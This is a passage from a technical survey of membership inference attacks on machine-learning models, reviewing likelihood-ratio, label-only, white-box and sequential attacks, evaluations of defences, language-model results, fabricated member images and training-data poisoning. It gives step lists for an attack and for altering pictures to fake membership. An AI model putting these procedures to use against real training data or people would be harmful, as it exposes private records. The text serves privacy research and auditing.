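In this model, thresholding the logit score is exactly the likelihood-ratio test for a single record. An attacker who sees all the confidences can also use how evenly the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong labels, because membership makes that spread less even.

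The factor a suggests that attacks work better on overconfident models and worse on ambiguous records or when models vary a lot, and the simulations show the same pattern. Small training sets make models vary more, but this doesn't mean they are safe. Zhu and colleagues hold overconfidence fixed when they change the variation, whereas a smaller training set usually increases both. For example, Tobaben and colleagues found that fine-tuned models leaked more when trained on fewer examples per class.

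The simulations mostly use Δ = 0.2, ε_a = 0.5, ε_e = 0.25 and ten labels. With these values, training on the record raises the average confidence in its true label from 0.5 to 0.6. We calculate that the best attack on this confidence has an advantage of 0.18. The simulated attack on decision sets did best at a threshold of q = 0.6, where the set can contain at most one label. This set contains the true label for 53% of models trained with the record and 35% of models trained without it, so the advantage is again 0.18. But at an FPR of 0.1%, an attacker who sees the confidence finds 0.56% of members, and one who sees the decision set finds only 0.15%. Averaged over all FPRs, Zhu and colleagues' simulated attackers did best with all the confidences and worst with the decision set.

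They also derive upper bounds on the advantage, which put the three attackers in the same order but are loose. For the true-label confidence in this example, the bound is 0.46. (A sharper form of the inequality they use, Pinsker's, would halve it.)

These simulations draw outputs from the Dirichlet distributions that the theory assumes, so they are a better test of the algebra than of real networks. Zhu and colleagues showed that these distributions fit the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, but they pooled many images of one class, while the theory concerns the outputs for one record across many models. It is less clear whether the wrong-label probabilities help on real models. On hospital records, Song and Mittal found that adding them gave no improvement over the true-label confidence alone.

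Some services return only the predicted label. An attacker who queries the target record itself can then run only the correctness attack. Peng, Roh and colleagues, in *OSLO*, still use one query but submit a different input.

1. The attacker trains networks of several architectures on records from the same population as the target model's training data.
2. The attacker alters the target picture little by little so that some of these networks misclassify it, and stops when the confidence of a separate validation network in the true label falls below a cut-off τ.
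3. The attacker queries the target model once with the altered picture and answers "member" if the model still returns the true label.

The alteration should be just large enough to mislead a model that hasn't trained on the picture but not one that has. Lowering τ increases the alteration, so fewer non-members keep their label and the FPR falls. Each value of τ produces a different query, so each point on the ROC curve comes from a separate query rather than a different cut-off on one output.

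On CIFAR-10, OSLO reached a precision of 96.2%, counting only settings that found more than 1% of members. The best earlier label-only attack reached 71.4% with 6,000 queries per record. On CIFAR-100, OSLO's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at least 22 times that of the earlier attacks. The earlier attacks use their queries to measure how much a picture must be altered to change its label, then compare that amount with one cut-off for all records. They have the same weakness as the loss-threshold attack, because an easy picture resists alteration whether or not the model trained on it. OSLO adapts the amount to each picture. Thousands of labels can still reveal at least as much as one, since an attacker with 6,000 queries could use one of them on OSLO's picture. The result therefore shows that the older attacks use their queries badly.

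If the test set was half members, a precision of 96.2% means the TPR was about 25 times the FPR. With the same ratio and 10% members, the precision would be 74%.

### When the attacker reads the parameters

Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the loss gains nothing from also seeing the parameters θ. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the density of θ falls exponentially with the total training loss.

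Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks, doesn't produce this distribution. At each step, SGD picks a small random batch of records and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the batch's loss. It would produce the assumed distribution if the steps shrank towards zero and the developer added specially chosen noise. In practice the steps stay fairly large, and the noise comes from the choice of batches.

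Suri and colleagues build on earlier results about how SGD behaves near a minimum of the training loss. Sampling batches adds more noise in directions where the loss curves steeply. Steep curvature also pulls the parameters back more strongly, and for small steps the two effects roughly cancel, so the parameters spread about equally in all directions around the minimum. Under Sablayrolles and colleagues' assumption, they would spread more widely in directions where the loss is flat.

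Leaving out the terms for regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), their log ratio for an attacker who knows all the other training records can be written as

ln ratio ≈ C · [ ℓ/(1 + κ) − (n/λ) · (‖θ − θ_in‖² − ‖θ − θ_out‖²) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on the target record, n is the number of training records, λ is the step size, κ is the momentum (how much of the previous step each new step repeats) and C is a positive constant. θ_in and θ_out are the minima of the training loss with and without the target record. The attacker mainly checks whether the observed parameters are closer to θ_in or θ_out. Adding the record moves the minimum by about −H⁻¹∇ℓ/n, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the record's loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An attacker who sees only the loss on one record can't calculate this movement.

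An example with two parameters shows why an attacker who reads the parameters can find more members than one who sees only the loss. Suppose a model multiplies each parameter by the matching feature of a record and predicts the sum, and the training loss curves ten times as steeply along the first parameter as along the second. If the target record's features are (1, 1), adding it moves the minimum in the direction (1, 10), because the loss rises more slowly along the second parameter. Suppose also that the trained parameters spread equally in all directions and that the minimum moves by two standard deviations. An attacker who reads the parameters then has an advantage of 0.68 and finds 14% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. The prediction on the target record depends only on the parameters' position along (1, 1), which shifts by 1.55 standard deviations, so an attacker who sees only the prediction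 has an advantage of 0.56 and finds 6.2% of members at the same FPR. If the parameters instead spread as Sablayrolles and colleagues assume, the two shifts are equal and reading the parameters does not improve the attack.

Suri and colleagues assume that training has settled around a minimum where the loss is not zero, and that adding the target record leaves the Hessian and the lowest achievable loss almost unchanged. They expect this to hold for large training sets and records that are not outliers, but outliers are usually the most exposed records. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are also close to the zero-loss case that the theory excludes. The formula therefore shows that access to the parameters can matter after ordinary training, but Suri and colleagues leave open how much it matters for large networks.

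The parameters could matter to an attacker who doesn't know the other training records, even if Sablayrolles and colleagues were right about training. This attacker must weight each possible set of those records by its probability given the parameters, as Lassila and colleagues do.

Suppose the target record's loss is 0.3, the temperature is 0.2, and the other records are either set A or set B, which are equally likely before the parameters are seen. The target's typical loss is 0.6 if the other records are A and 0.1 if they are B. With even prior odds of membership, the probability that the target is a member is 82% given A and 27% given B. If A is nine times as likely as B given the parameters, the probability of membership is 76%. If B is nine times as likely as A, it is 32%. The best guess about membership can therefore differ between two models that have the same loss on the target record.

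This does not show that the attacker needs the parameters, because under Sablayrolles and colleagues' assumption, the probability of the parameters given a training set depends on them only through the losses on the records in that set. An attacker with a list of all candidate records could query the model on each one and calculate the weights. The argument about weights shows that one output is not enough, and Suri and colleagues' argument about SGD shows that even unlimited black-box queries of this kind may not be enough. Calculating the weights is impractical in either case, since an exact calculation would need separate reference models for every combination of target record and possible training set.

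### The Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues turned their formula into the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA). It needs no reference models, but the attacker must have the parameters, the training settings and every training record except the target. They compared it with online LiRA, which used 127 reference models.

| Data | LiRA, AUC | IHA, AUC | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | IHA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
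|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| MNIST-Odd (is a digit odd or even?) | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |

IHA was clearly better only on the shopping records. On FashionMNIST, the difference in AUC was smaller than the standard deviation of either result. IHA did worse on MNIST-Odd, although Suri and colleagues included that task because its squared loss fits their assumptions especially well. All the models are very small because the Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. The FashionMNIST network has six hidden neurons.

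IHA also did badly on a larger, four-layer network trained on a smaller sample of the shopping records, with an AUC of 0.691 compared with LiRA's 0.843. The Hessian had eigenvalues close to zero, so the attacker had to add a constant to all of them before inverting it. Increasing this constant from 0.2 to 0.5 raised IHA's AUC to 0.768. It also raised IHA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0.16% to 12.1%, above LiRA's 9.1%. Suri and colleagues know of no way to choose the constant before the audit.

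Much of IHA's success on the shopping records probably comes from knowing the other training records. At the end of training, the average gradient over the whole training set is close to zero. If the average over the known records isn't zero, some missing record must account for the difference, and the attacker can check whether the target record does. This check needs both the parameters and the other records. When Suri and colleagues gave the attacker only a random part of the other records, the results on the smaller sample fell sharply.

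| Share of the other records known | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.1% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.2% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 0.638 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.1% |

With 90% of the records, IHA's AUC was already below LiRA's AUC of 0.743 on the same data and network. Its TPR at the low FPR was still above LiRA's 2.8%, but fell below it with 80% of the records.

To separate the two kinds of knowledge, Suri and colleagues also tested black-box attackers who know all the other training records. These attackers train reference models on exactly those records, so the models differ only because of randomness in training. The test used 1,000 candidate records from the smaller sample.

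| Attack | Sees the parameters | Knows the other records | Reference models trained with the target | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHA | yes | yes | none needed | 0.791 |
| Online LiRA | no | no | yes | 0.767 |
| Leave-one-out attack of Ye and colleagues | no | yes | no | 0.737 |
| Offline LiRA, leave-one-out | no | yes | no | 0.633 |

The controls don't support Suri and colleagues' conclusion that IHA's advantage comes mainly from the parameters, because both leave-one-out attacks did worse than ordinary LiRA despite using more information. An attacker who knows the other records could ignore them and run ordinary LiRA, so the best leave-one-out attack must have an AUC of at least about 0.767. The two attacks therefore scored low because they used the extra information poorly.

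One likely cause is that neither leave-one-out attack uses models trained with the target record, while online LiRA does. A fairer control would be to train many models on the known records with the target and many without it, then calculate the likelihood ratio of the target model's output. Suri and colleagues didn't run this test, so the gap of 0.024 between IHA and LiRA could come from access to the parameters, knowledge of the other records or the combination of the two.

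There is other evidence that LiRA and IHA use different information. At an FPR of about 30%, each attack found about 65% of members, but the published agreement rates imply that only 36% were found by both. If the attacks were independent, both would have found 42%. This pattern doesn't hold at every cut-off, since the overlap was larger than chance at an FPR of about 5%. An auditor who has the parameters and the training data can run both attacks.

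### Successive versions of a model

Many developers release a new version of a model after training it on more data, and an attacker may see several versions. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, derive the likelihood-ratio test for this case. At each step, the developer receives a batch of n new records and releases a result calculated from all the data so far. The attacker tests whether the target record was in the batch from step t.

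Suppose a hospital publishes an updated average of its patients' measurements after each batch. If A_t is the average published at step t, the attacker can recover the average of the new batch alone:

batch average = t · A_t − (t − 1) · A_(t−1)

The other published averages carry no further information about the target, so the exact likelihood ratio depends only on this batch average. Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property. An attacker who sees only the last of T averages has to find the target among nT patients instead of n, so m in the earlier formula for a published average is T times smaller.

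For example, suppose the hospital adds 1,000 patients a month for ten months and the target's squared Mahalanobis distance is 4,000. For an attacker who sees the averages from just before and just after the target's month, m is 4, the advantage is 0.68 and the TPR is 14% at an FPR of 0.1%. For an attacker who sees only the final average, m is 0.4, the advantage is 0.25 and the TPR is 0.7% at the same FPR.

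An attacker may know the month from a subscription date, for instance. An attacker who doesn't know it can average the likelihood ratios for all the months, which is optimal if every month is equally likely, or take the largest ratio. In Michel and colleagues' simulations, both methods did worse than a test that uses the known month but better than one that uses only the final average.

For models trained with SGD, Michel and colleagues assume that the average gradient of a batch is normally distributed. The white-box attacker compares the change in the parameters between two releases with the gradient of the target record. The black-box attacker queries both versions with the target record and uses the difference or ratio of the two losses. The isolation property fails if the developer uses the record again in later steps, if the attacker can't see the version just before the record arrived,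 or if the training method carries over momentum from earlier steps.

They tested the attacks by auditing a simple classifier of clothing pictures, trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and released in five versions. Each audit ran 1,900 rounds with one planted record, which they chose from 1,000 candidates because its gradient was the most unusual. The white-box attack gave a larger lower bound on ε than either black-box attack on the same two versions, and than LiRA on the final version alone. It was also the strongest at ε = 1, 2 and 4.

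This comparison is a cleaner test of whether parameters help than the leave-one-out controls of Suri and colleagues. The white-box attacker doesn't know the other training records and estimates typical gradients from 1,000 reference records. The planted record is also the same in every round, so the auditors can set the black-box cut-offs from trial runs without estimating how difficult the record is. But the black-box attackers combine the two losses in a fixed way instead of calculating their joint likelihood ratio, and they query only the planted record. A better black-box attack might close part of the gap. The classifier is also too simple to show how large the gap would be for a deep network.

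## Tests when the attacker's knowledge is wrong or incomplete

The likelihood-ratio test is optimal only for an attacker who knows both distributions. Attackers estimate these distributions with reference models, and the estimates are wrong if the developer used different data, a different training method or a defence that the attacker doesn't know about. Such errors can rank records in the wrong order, which lowers the ROC curve, or put the cut-off in the wrong place.

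The record in the LiRA example shows the effect of a wrong cut-off. An attacker who wants an FPR of 0.1% answers "member" above a score of 6.63 and catches 5.1% of members. If the developer's models generalise slightly better than the attacker's, so that the true mean score without the record is 2.5 instead of 2, the same cut-off has an FPR of 0.29%. If 10% of the candidates are members, the share of "member" answers that are correct drops from 85% to 66%. Most published experiments can't reveal this error, because the researchers set the cut-off on the target model's own scores.

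### Reference models trained on the wrong data

The usual design trains models on random halves of one dataset, so the attacker has some of the developer's records, which a real attacker probably wouldn't have. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this matters using CINIC-10, which adds 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10. They trained the target model and 128 reference models on 50,000 pictures each and ran the offline attack in three settings.

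In the first setting, the reference models trained on samples from all of CINIC-10, including the target's training images. In the second, they trained only on images outside the target's training set. The attack worked equally well in both. The overlap might matter more with smaller datasets. Jälkö and colleagues showed that sampling from a shared pool reduces the variation between models, but here each model used less than a fifth of the pool, so the effect would be small.

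In the third setting, the developer trained on CIFAR-10 and the attacker on the ImageNet pictures. The TPR at low FPRs fell, but the AUC was much higher than before, and Carlini and colleagues do not explain why. The attack may have partly detected which dataset a picture came from. That would happen if the non-members included ImageNet pictures, because the reference models, unlike the target model, were not trained on CIFAR-10. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that training the reference models on the wrong data improved the attack.

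### Reference models trained with the wrong recipe

Carlini and colleagues also varied the target model's architecture, optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and data augmentation (the altered copies of each picture used in training), and tested the attack when the attacker guessed each of these wrongly. They used 64 reference models and shared variances, and evaluated the attack at an FPR of 0.1%.

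The attack was strongest when the attacker guessed the target model's architecture correctly, but a similar architecture did almost as well. Using reference models half as wide as the target made little difference for one wide residual network, as did the choice between three common optimisers. Augmentation mattered most. The tests covered no augmentation, mirroring, mirroring with shifts, and mirroring with shifts and blanked-out patches. The attacker's guess about augmentation determines both how the reference models train and which altered copies the attacker sends to the target model.

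They then attacked CIFAR-10 networks that someone else had trained on the dataset's 50,000 training pictures. They used the same published code to train 256 reference models, each on a random 50,000 of all 60,000 pictures, so on average a picture was in 213 training sets and missing from 43. Against a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, LiRA found about 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1% when the reference models were also ResNet-34s, and about 4% when they were 18-layer or 50-layer versions.

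So LiRA tolerates a moderately wrong training recipe. However, the attackers in these tests were wrong about only one thing at a time, and in the last test they had the developer's training code. The experiments also measured only how well the attack ranked examples, with the cut-off chosen in hindsight.

### Defences and attacks adapted to them

A developer who uses a defence deliberately changes the in- and out-distributions. An attacker who ignores the defence then has the wrong distributions, or uses an output that no longer contains the evidence of membership. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested five defences on CIFAR-10 with versions of LiRA adapted to each one.

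- HAMP changes the training objective, then replaces the model's confidences with random ones that keep the labels in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level, by raising it again whenever it does.
- SELENA trains several "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains the final model to imitate, for each record, only the teachers that never saw it.
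- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic pictures that imitate the private ones, with labels from a model trained on the private data.
- Self-supervised learning first trains a network on the pictures without labels, then fits a simple classifier on top.

Standard LiRA can miss leakage from models that use HAMP or self-supervised learning. HAMP's random confidences hide most of the information a confidence threshold would use, but HAMP keeps the predicted label, which label-only attacks can still exploit. With self-supervised learning, the network may memorise an image in the first training stage, while LiRA computes its score from the confidence of the classifier trained in the second.

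The choice of records to test matters as much as the choice of attack. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person is in the training set. Measured over a whole dataset, any attack on this defence has a TPR that exceeds its FPR by at most one divided by the number of records. With 50,000 records, that is 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would look almost perfect even though it fully reveals that person's membership.

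The same problem occurs in a milder form in ordinary training. One study used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure the TPR for each picture separately. It found a TPR of 4% over the whole dataset and 99.9% for the most exposed record, which are the figures Jälkö and colleagues cite. Many of the most exposed pictures were mislabeled or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries, records chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural one. For ordinary training, they used pictures with random wrong labels, which gave nearly the same ROC curve as the single most exposed picture. The 500 most exposed natural pictures would have given a TPR of only 63%, because exposure falls quickly down the ranking. A defence that ignores labels needs different canaries, since a wrong label then doesn't make a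 picture stand out.

For each defence they trained 64 models. Each of the 500 canaries was in a random half of the training sets, and the other 49,500 pictures were in all of them. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as reference models, which gave 32,000 guesses. Half of the guesses were about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allowed 16 false positives.

The earlier evaluations underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. That factor reflects both a better attack and a focus on the most exposed records, so it doesn't measure how much an unadapted attack misses on ordinary records. The attacker's reference models also shared 49,500 training records with the target, so the out-distribution is narrower than an outsider would find. But Rita and colleagues' results with RelaxLoss also suggest that such defences protect outliers poorly.

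Aerni and colleagues then compared the defences with DP-SGD. The original papers had compared them with DP-SGD models that classified at most 80% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which made the defences look like the only way to get good accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to at least 88% accuracy, the same level as the five defences, by adding much less noise. It leaked less than all five. Its formal guarantee was worthless at that level of noise, so this is evidence about known attacks only. (At very high accuracy, ε can exceed 100 million.)

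### How often a "member" verdict is right

The precision of an attack also depends on the share π of the candidates who are members. The correct flags are in proportion to π · TPR and the wrong ones to (1 − π) · FPR, so their ratio gives the odds:

odds that a flagged record is a member = π/(1 − π) · TPR/FPR

On CIFAR-10, LiRA had a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, so a "member" verdict multiplies the odds of membership by 84. The table gives the result for 100,000 candidates.

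| Share of members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 50 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 840 | 90 | 90.3% |
| 1% | 84 | 99 | 45.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.4 | 99.9 | 7.8% |

At least 18% of the candidates must be members for the attack to reach 95% precision. With a stricter cut-off, at an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of members. A positive result then multiplies the odds of membership by 2,200, which gives a precision of 96% even when only 1% of candidates are members.

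It is hard to find that cut-off without knowing who the members are. Jebreel and Sánchez examined this problem when they re-tested LiRA on 256 CIFAR-10 models. When they set the cut-off on the target's own scores, as most papers do, an FPR of 0.001% allowed no false positives among the 25,000 non-members, so precision was 100% by construction, whatever the share of members. They then set the cut-off as a real attacker would have to, by finding the one that gives the chosen FPR on each reference model and taking the median.

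| How the developer trained the models | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe of the 2021 experiments | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, fine-tuning a network trained on ImageNet | 0.08% | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

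The first recipe produces very overconfident models. Their average loss on new pictures is 71 times that on training pictures, so the in- and out-distributions are far apart and a slightly wrong cut-off does little harm. With stronger measures against overfitting, the loss on new pictures is only about twice that on training pictures, and the cut-offs transfer badly from one model to another.

The precisions in the table are averages over the 256 models, which hides how uneven the errors were. In the second row, the FPR has a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points, 14 times its average. One model with an FPR of about 7.5% and almost no false positives in the rest would produce these figures. If we pool the accusations across all 256 models, the average rates imply a precision of only 43% when 10% of the examples are members, compared with 90.9% in the table. An attacker usually has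 one target model and can't tell whether its FPR is unusually high.

But much of this weakness comes from estimating a separate variance for each record. With shared variances, LiRA found 0.64% of members in the models in the second row at an actual FPR of 0.002%. Its precision was 96.7% when 10% of candidates were members and 80.1% when 1% were. For the fine-tuned models, the precisions were 83.5% and 59.3%, respectively.

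### Whether the threat is real

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* concludes from results like these that membership attacks are a weak threat in practice, and that strong defences such as differential privacy may reduce accuracy for little benefit. The review sets five conditions that an attack must meet at the same time.

1. The training data must make a sensitive disclosure possible.
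2. The target model must not be badly overfitted, which the review defines as an accuracy gap of at most ten percentage points between training and new data.
3. The target model must be good enough to deploy, with an accuracy within 5% of the best available.
4. The attack must find some members at an FPR near zero and reach 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members.
5. The attack must be affordable. The review rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as high-cost.

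No attack in the review meets all five conditions. The fourth concerns the likelihood-ratio test, and LiRA with shared variances meets it on the CIFAR-10 models that Jebreel and Sánchez trained to limit overfitting, though it finds fewer than one in 150 members. It fails the fifth condition because it uses 255 reference models. Whether that should count against it depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker can use the same reference models for all 50,000 candidates, and small models take little compute to train, but checking one name against a large model this way would take far too much compute.

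The first condition is harder to defend. The review says that inferring a person's attributes with certainty requires training data that covers the whole population, but it also argues that membership then reveals nothing new. No attack could meet this condition, however accurate, so we learn nothing about an attack when it fails. The condition also has little bearing on datasets where membership alone is sensitive.

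### Language models trained for the purpose

People most want to know what was in the training data of large language models, but these are also the models for which estimating the two distributions takes the most computation. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe LiRA experiments in which the AUC stayed below 0.7 after one pass over the training data. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a pool of up to about 100 million web texts. Earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000 texts.

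Departing from normal training practice made the attack stronger. Its AUC against a 140-million-parameter model was 0.573 after one pass over the training data and 0.797 after ten. For models of this size trained on 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts. Larger models leaked more when the number of texts was fixed at 8.3 million, but not when the data grew along with the model.

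Even the strongest accusations were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of all candidates were members, so being in the top 1,000 raised a text's odds of membership by a factor of only about 2.5. If 10% of the candidates had been members, we would expect about 22% of these accusations to be right.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract those 1,000 texts by giving the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each one. The highest probability of the model continuing any of them with the original text was 0.0067, and for most texts it was practically zero. So an attacker can detect that a model trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

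### How stable the verdict on one record is

The AUC doesn't measure whether the attack would classify a particular text the same way if the target model were retrained. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 versions of a 302-million-parameter model on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the data. They attacked every version with the same 128 reference models and calibrated the cut-off separately for each version. The AUC hardly varied, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

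For each text, they calculated the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the target give opposite verdicts. If a fraction q of the versions give the verdict "member", the flip rate is about 2q(1 − q), which is 0 when all the versions give the same verdict and about 0.5 when they split evenly. They call a text's verdict a coin flip if a statistical test can't distinguish q from one half, which for 127 versions means that between 52 and 75 of them give the verdict "member".

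At an FPR of 2%, 18.4% of members had coin-flip verdicts, and 39.8% had a flip rate of at least 0.4, meaning that q was between about 28% and 72%. Among non-members, these shares were 0.03% and 0.2%. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct "member" verdicts were on coin-flip texts.

For some texts, a "member" verdict that retraining would often reverse can still be strong evidence, although Hayes and colleagues conclude that such verdicts are not reliable evidence about the text even when they are correct. Suppose models trained on a text flag it half of the time, while models trained without it flag it 2% of the time. Retraining would often reverse the verdict, but a "member" verdict is still 25 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. A "non-member" verdict is about half as likely for a member, so it is weak evidence. The contrast between 18.4% of members and 0.03% of non-members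 suggests that many unstable texts are of this kind. For others, the in- and out-distributions overlap heavily, as in the example that Hayes and colleagues plot. Models trained without the text then also flag it fairly often, so the verdict means little either way. The flip rate on members alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Part of the instability comes from the order of training, which changes with the seed. Texts that the model saw late in training were easier to detect, probably because it partly forgets earlier ones. Longer texts were also easier to detect.

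Image models show similar instability when the reference models also change. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the same settings. At an FPR of 0.001%, two runs agreed on about half of the pictures that either one flagged. The 12 runs flagged 4,833 pictures at least once, but only 367 every time. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that combining the positive verdicts of several runs catches more members but also raises the FPR. Only the loss-threshold attack gave the same verdicts every time, since it has no random component.

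Ranking pictures gave more consistent results across runs than flagging them. When Jebreel and Sánchez took the 2.24% of pictures with the largest gap between typical in- and out-scores, 368 were again common to all 12 runs, but only 2,280 appeared in at least one.

### Models that outsiders can't retrain

According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), LiRA typically needs dozens of reference models trained under the same conditions as the target, which is prohibitive for large modern models. An outsider attacking a frontier model usually also lacks its training recipe and data. Smaller models can substitute only if a text is about as hard to predict for them as for the target, and the outsider can't check this.

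Attacks without reference models need less computation, but researchers can easily misjudge how well they work. Some studies treat texts published before a model's training cut-off as members and later ones as non-members, and report AUCs of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues object that the two groups differ in more than membership. The attack may be detecting the date of a text, which is another form of the red-and-blue problem. When members and non-members come from the same population, such attacks often do barely better than guessing.

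*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, measures how well a classifier that only counts words, and never queries the model, can tell members from non-members. An attack's AUC is evidence of leakage only to the extent that differences between the members' and non-members' text can't explain it.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts how often a sentence occurs in the training data instead of comparing members with non-members. This is possible for OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of language models whose training data are public. If the loss reflected membership, it should fall as the number of copies rises. The signal was flat, within noise, from 1 to 1,000 copies and appeared only above that. In over 90% of pairs, the models gave an original sentence a higher probability than an edited version of it, by a factor of about 1.5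 per token. But editing a sentence can make it less natural, so this gap may not come from training on the original.

An outsider therefore can't attach a trustworthy FPR to a claim that a deployed model was trained on a particular document, however strong the score. The weak results don't rule out leakage either, because Hayes and colleagues attacked models of up to 1 billion parameters, and their AUCs are averages that can hide a few very exposed texts. A developer could measure the leakage far better than an outsider, but would still have to pay for the reference models.

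Fine-tuned models differ because the private dataset is small and the attacker can often download the base model. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on clinical notes. A ratio attack with a reference model reached an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.810 for an attack using only the loss. With two other training seeds, the ratio attack scored 0.807 and 0.809, and the loss attack scored 0.741 and 0.742. The seed affected the AUC about as much as the choice of attack did, but the ratio attack scored higher with all three seeds.

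### Records altered to look like members

All these tests assume that the challenger draws the target record from the population without looking at the model. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its game, a third player, the fabricator, may slightly alter each non-member picture before the attacker sees it, to try to make the attacker answer "member". Someone might do this to support a false claim that a company trained on their pictures.

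The fabricator looks for the altered picture on which the target model has the highest confidence in the true label, while keeping every pixel close to its original value. One setting lets each pixel change by up to 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a difference people can't see.

1. The fabricator calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and averages this with the directions from earlier steps.
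2. The fabricator moves every pixel by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Any pixel that has moved too far goes back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. The fabricator repeats this with smaller and smaller steps, and keeps the picture with the lowest loss.

The method needs the model's parameters, but Gao and colleagues note that existing techniques could replace them with repeated queries.

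The alteration defeats a loss threshold by raising the model's confidence. It also defeats LiRA and RMIA, whose scores tend to rise with that confidence. In the earlier LiRA example, a non-member with a typical score of 2, or 88% confidence, has a likelihood ratio of about 1/60. If the alteration raises the confidence to 99.9%, the ratio becomes 51, provided that the reference models score the altered picture much as they scored the original. The mathematics of the test is still correct, but its out-distribution describes models trained independently of the picture. The fabricator chose the picture to suit one particular model, so it is easy to produce a score that would be very rare for an unaltered non-member.

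Gao and colleagues found that altered pictures can be detected by the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how sharply the loss changes when the picture does. The search pushes a picture towards a region where this gradient is small, so altered non-members had smaller gradients than true members, even at the same confidence. Two standard detectors that compare the network's internal features did much worse, because altered pictures and true members have nearly identical features. Gao and colleagues also built the gradient into existing attacks to make them more robust. A fabricator who knows about this check could try to raise the confidence while keeping the gradient large, so, as with defences, a detector needs testing against fabricators who adapt to it.

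Training data can also be manipulated to mislead a membership test. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) study language models under a looser definition of membership, where a text also counts as a member if the training data contain something with a similar meaning. They poison the training data so that a test gives the wrong answer for a chosen text, and existing tests then do much worse than guessing. They also prove a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its robustness to such poisoning.
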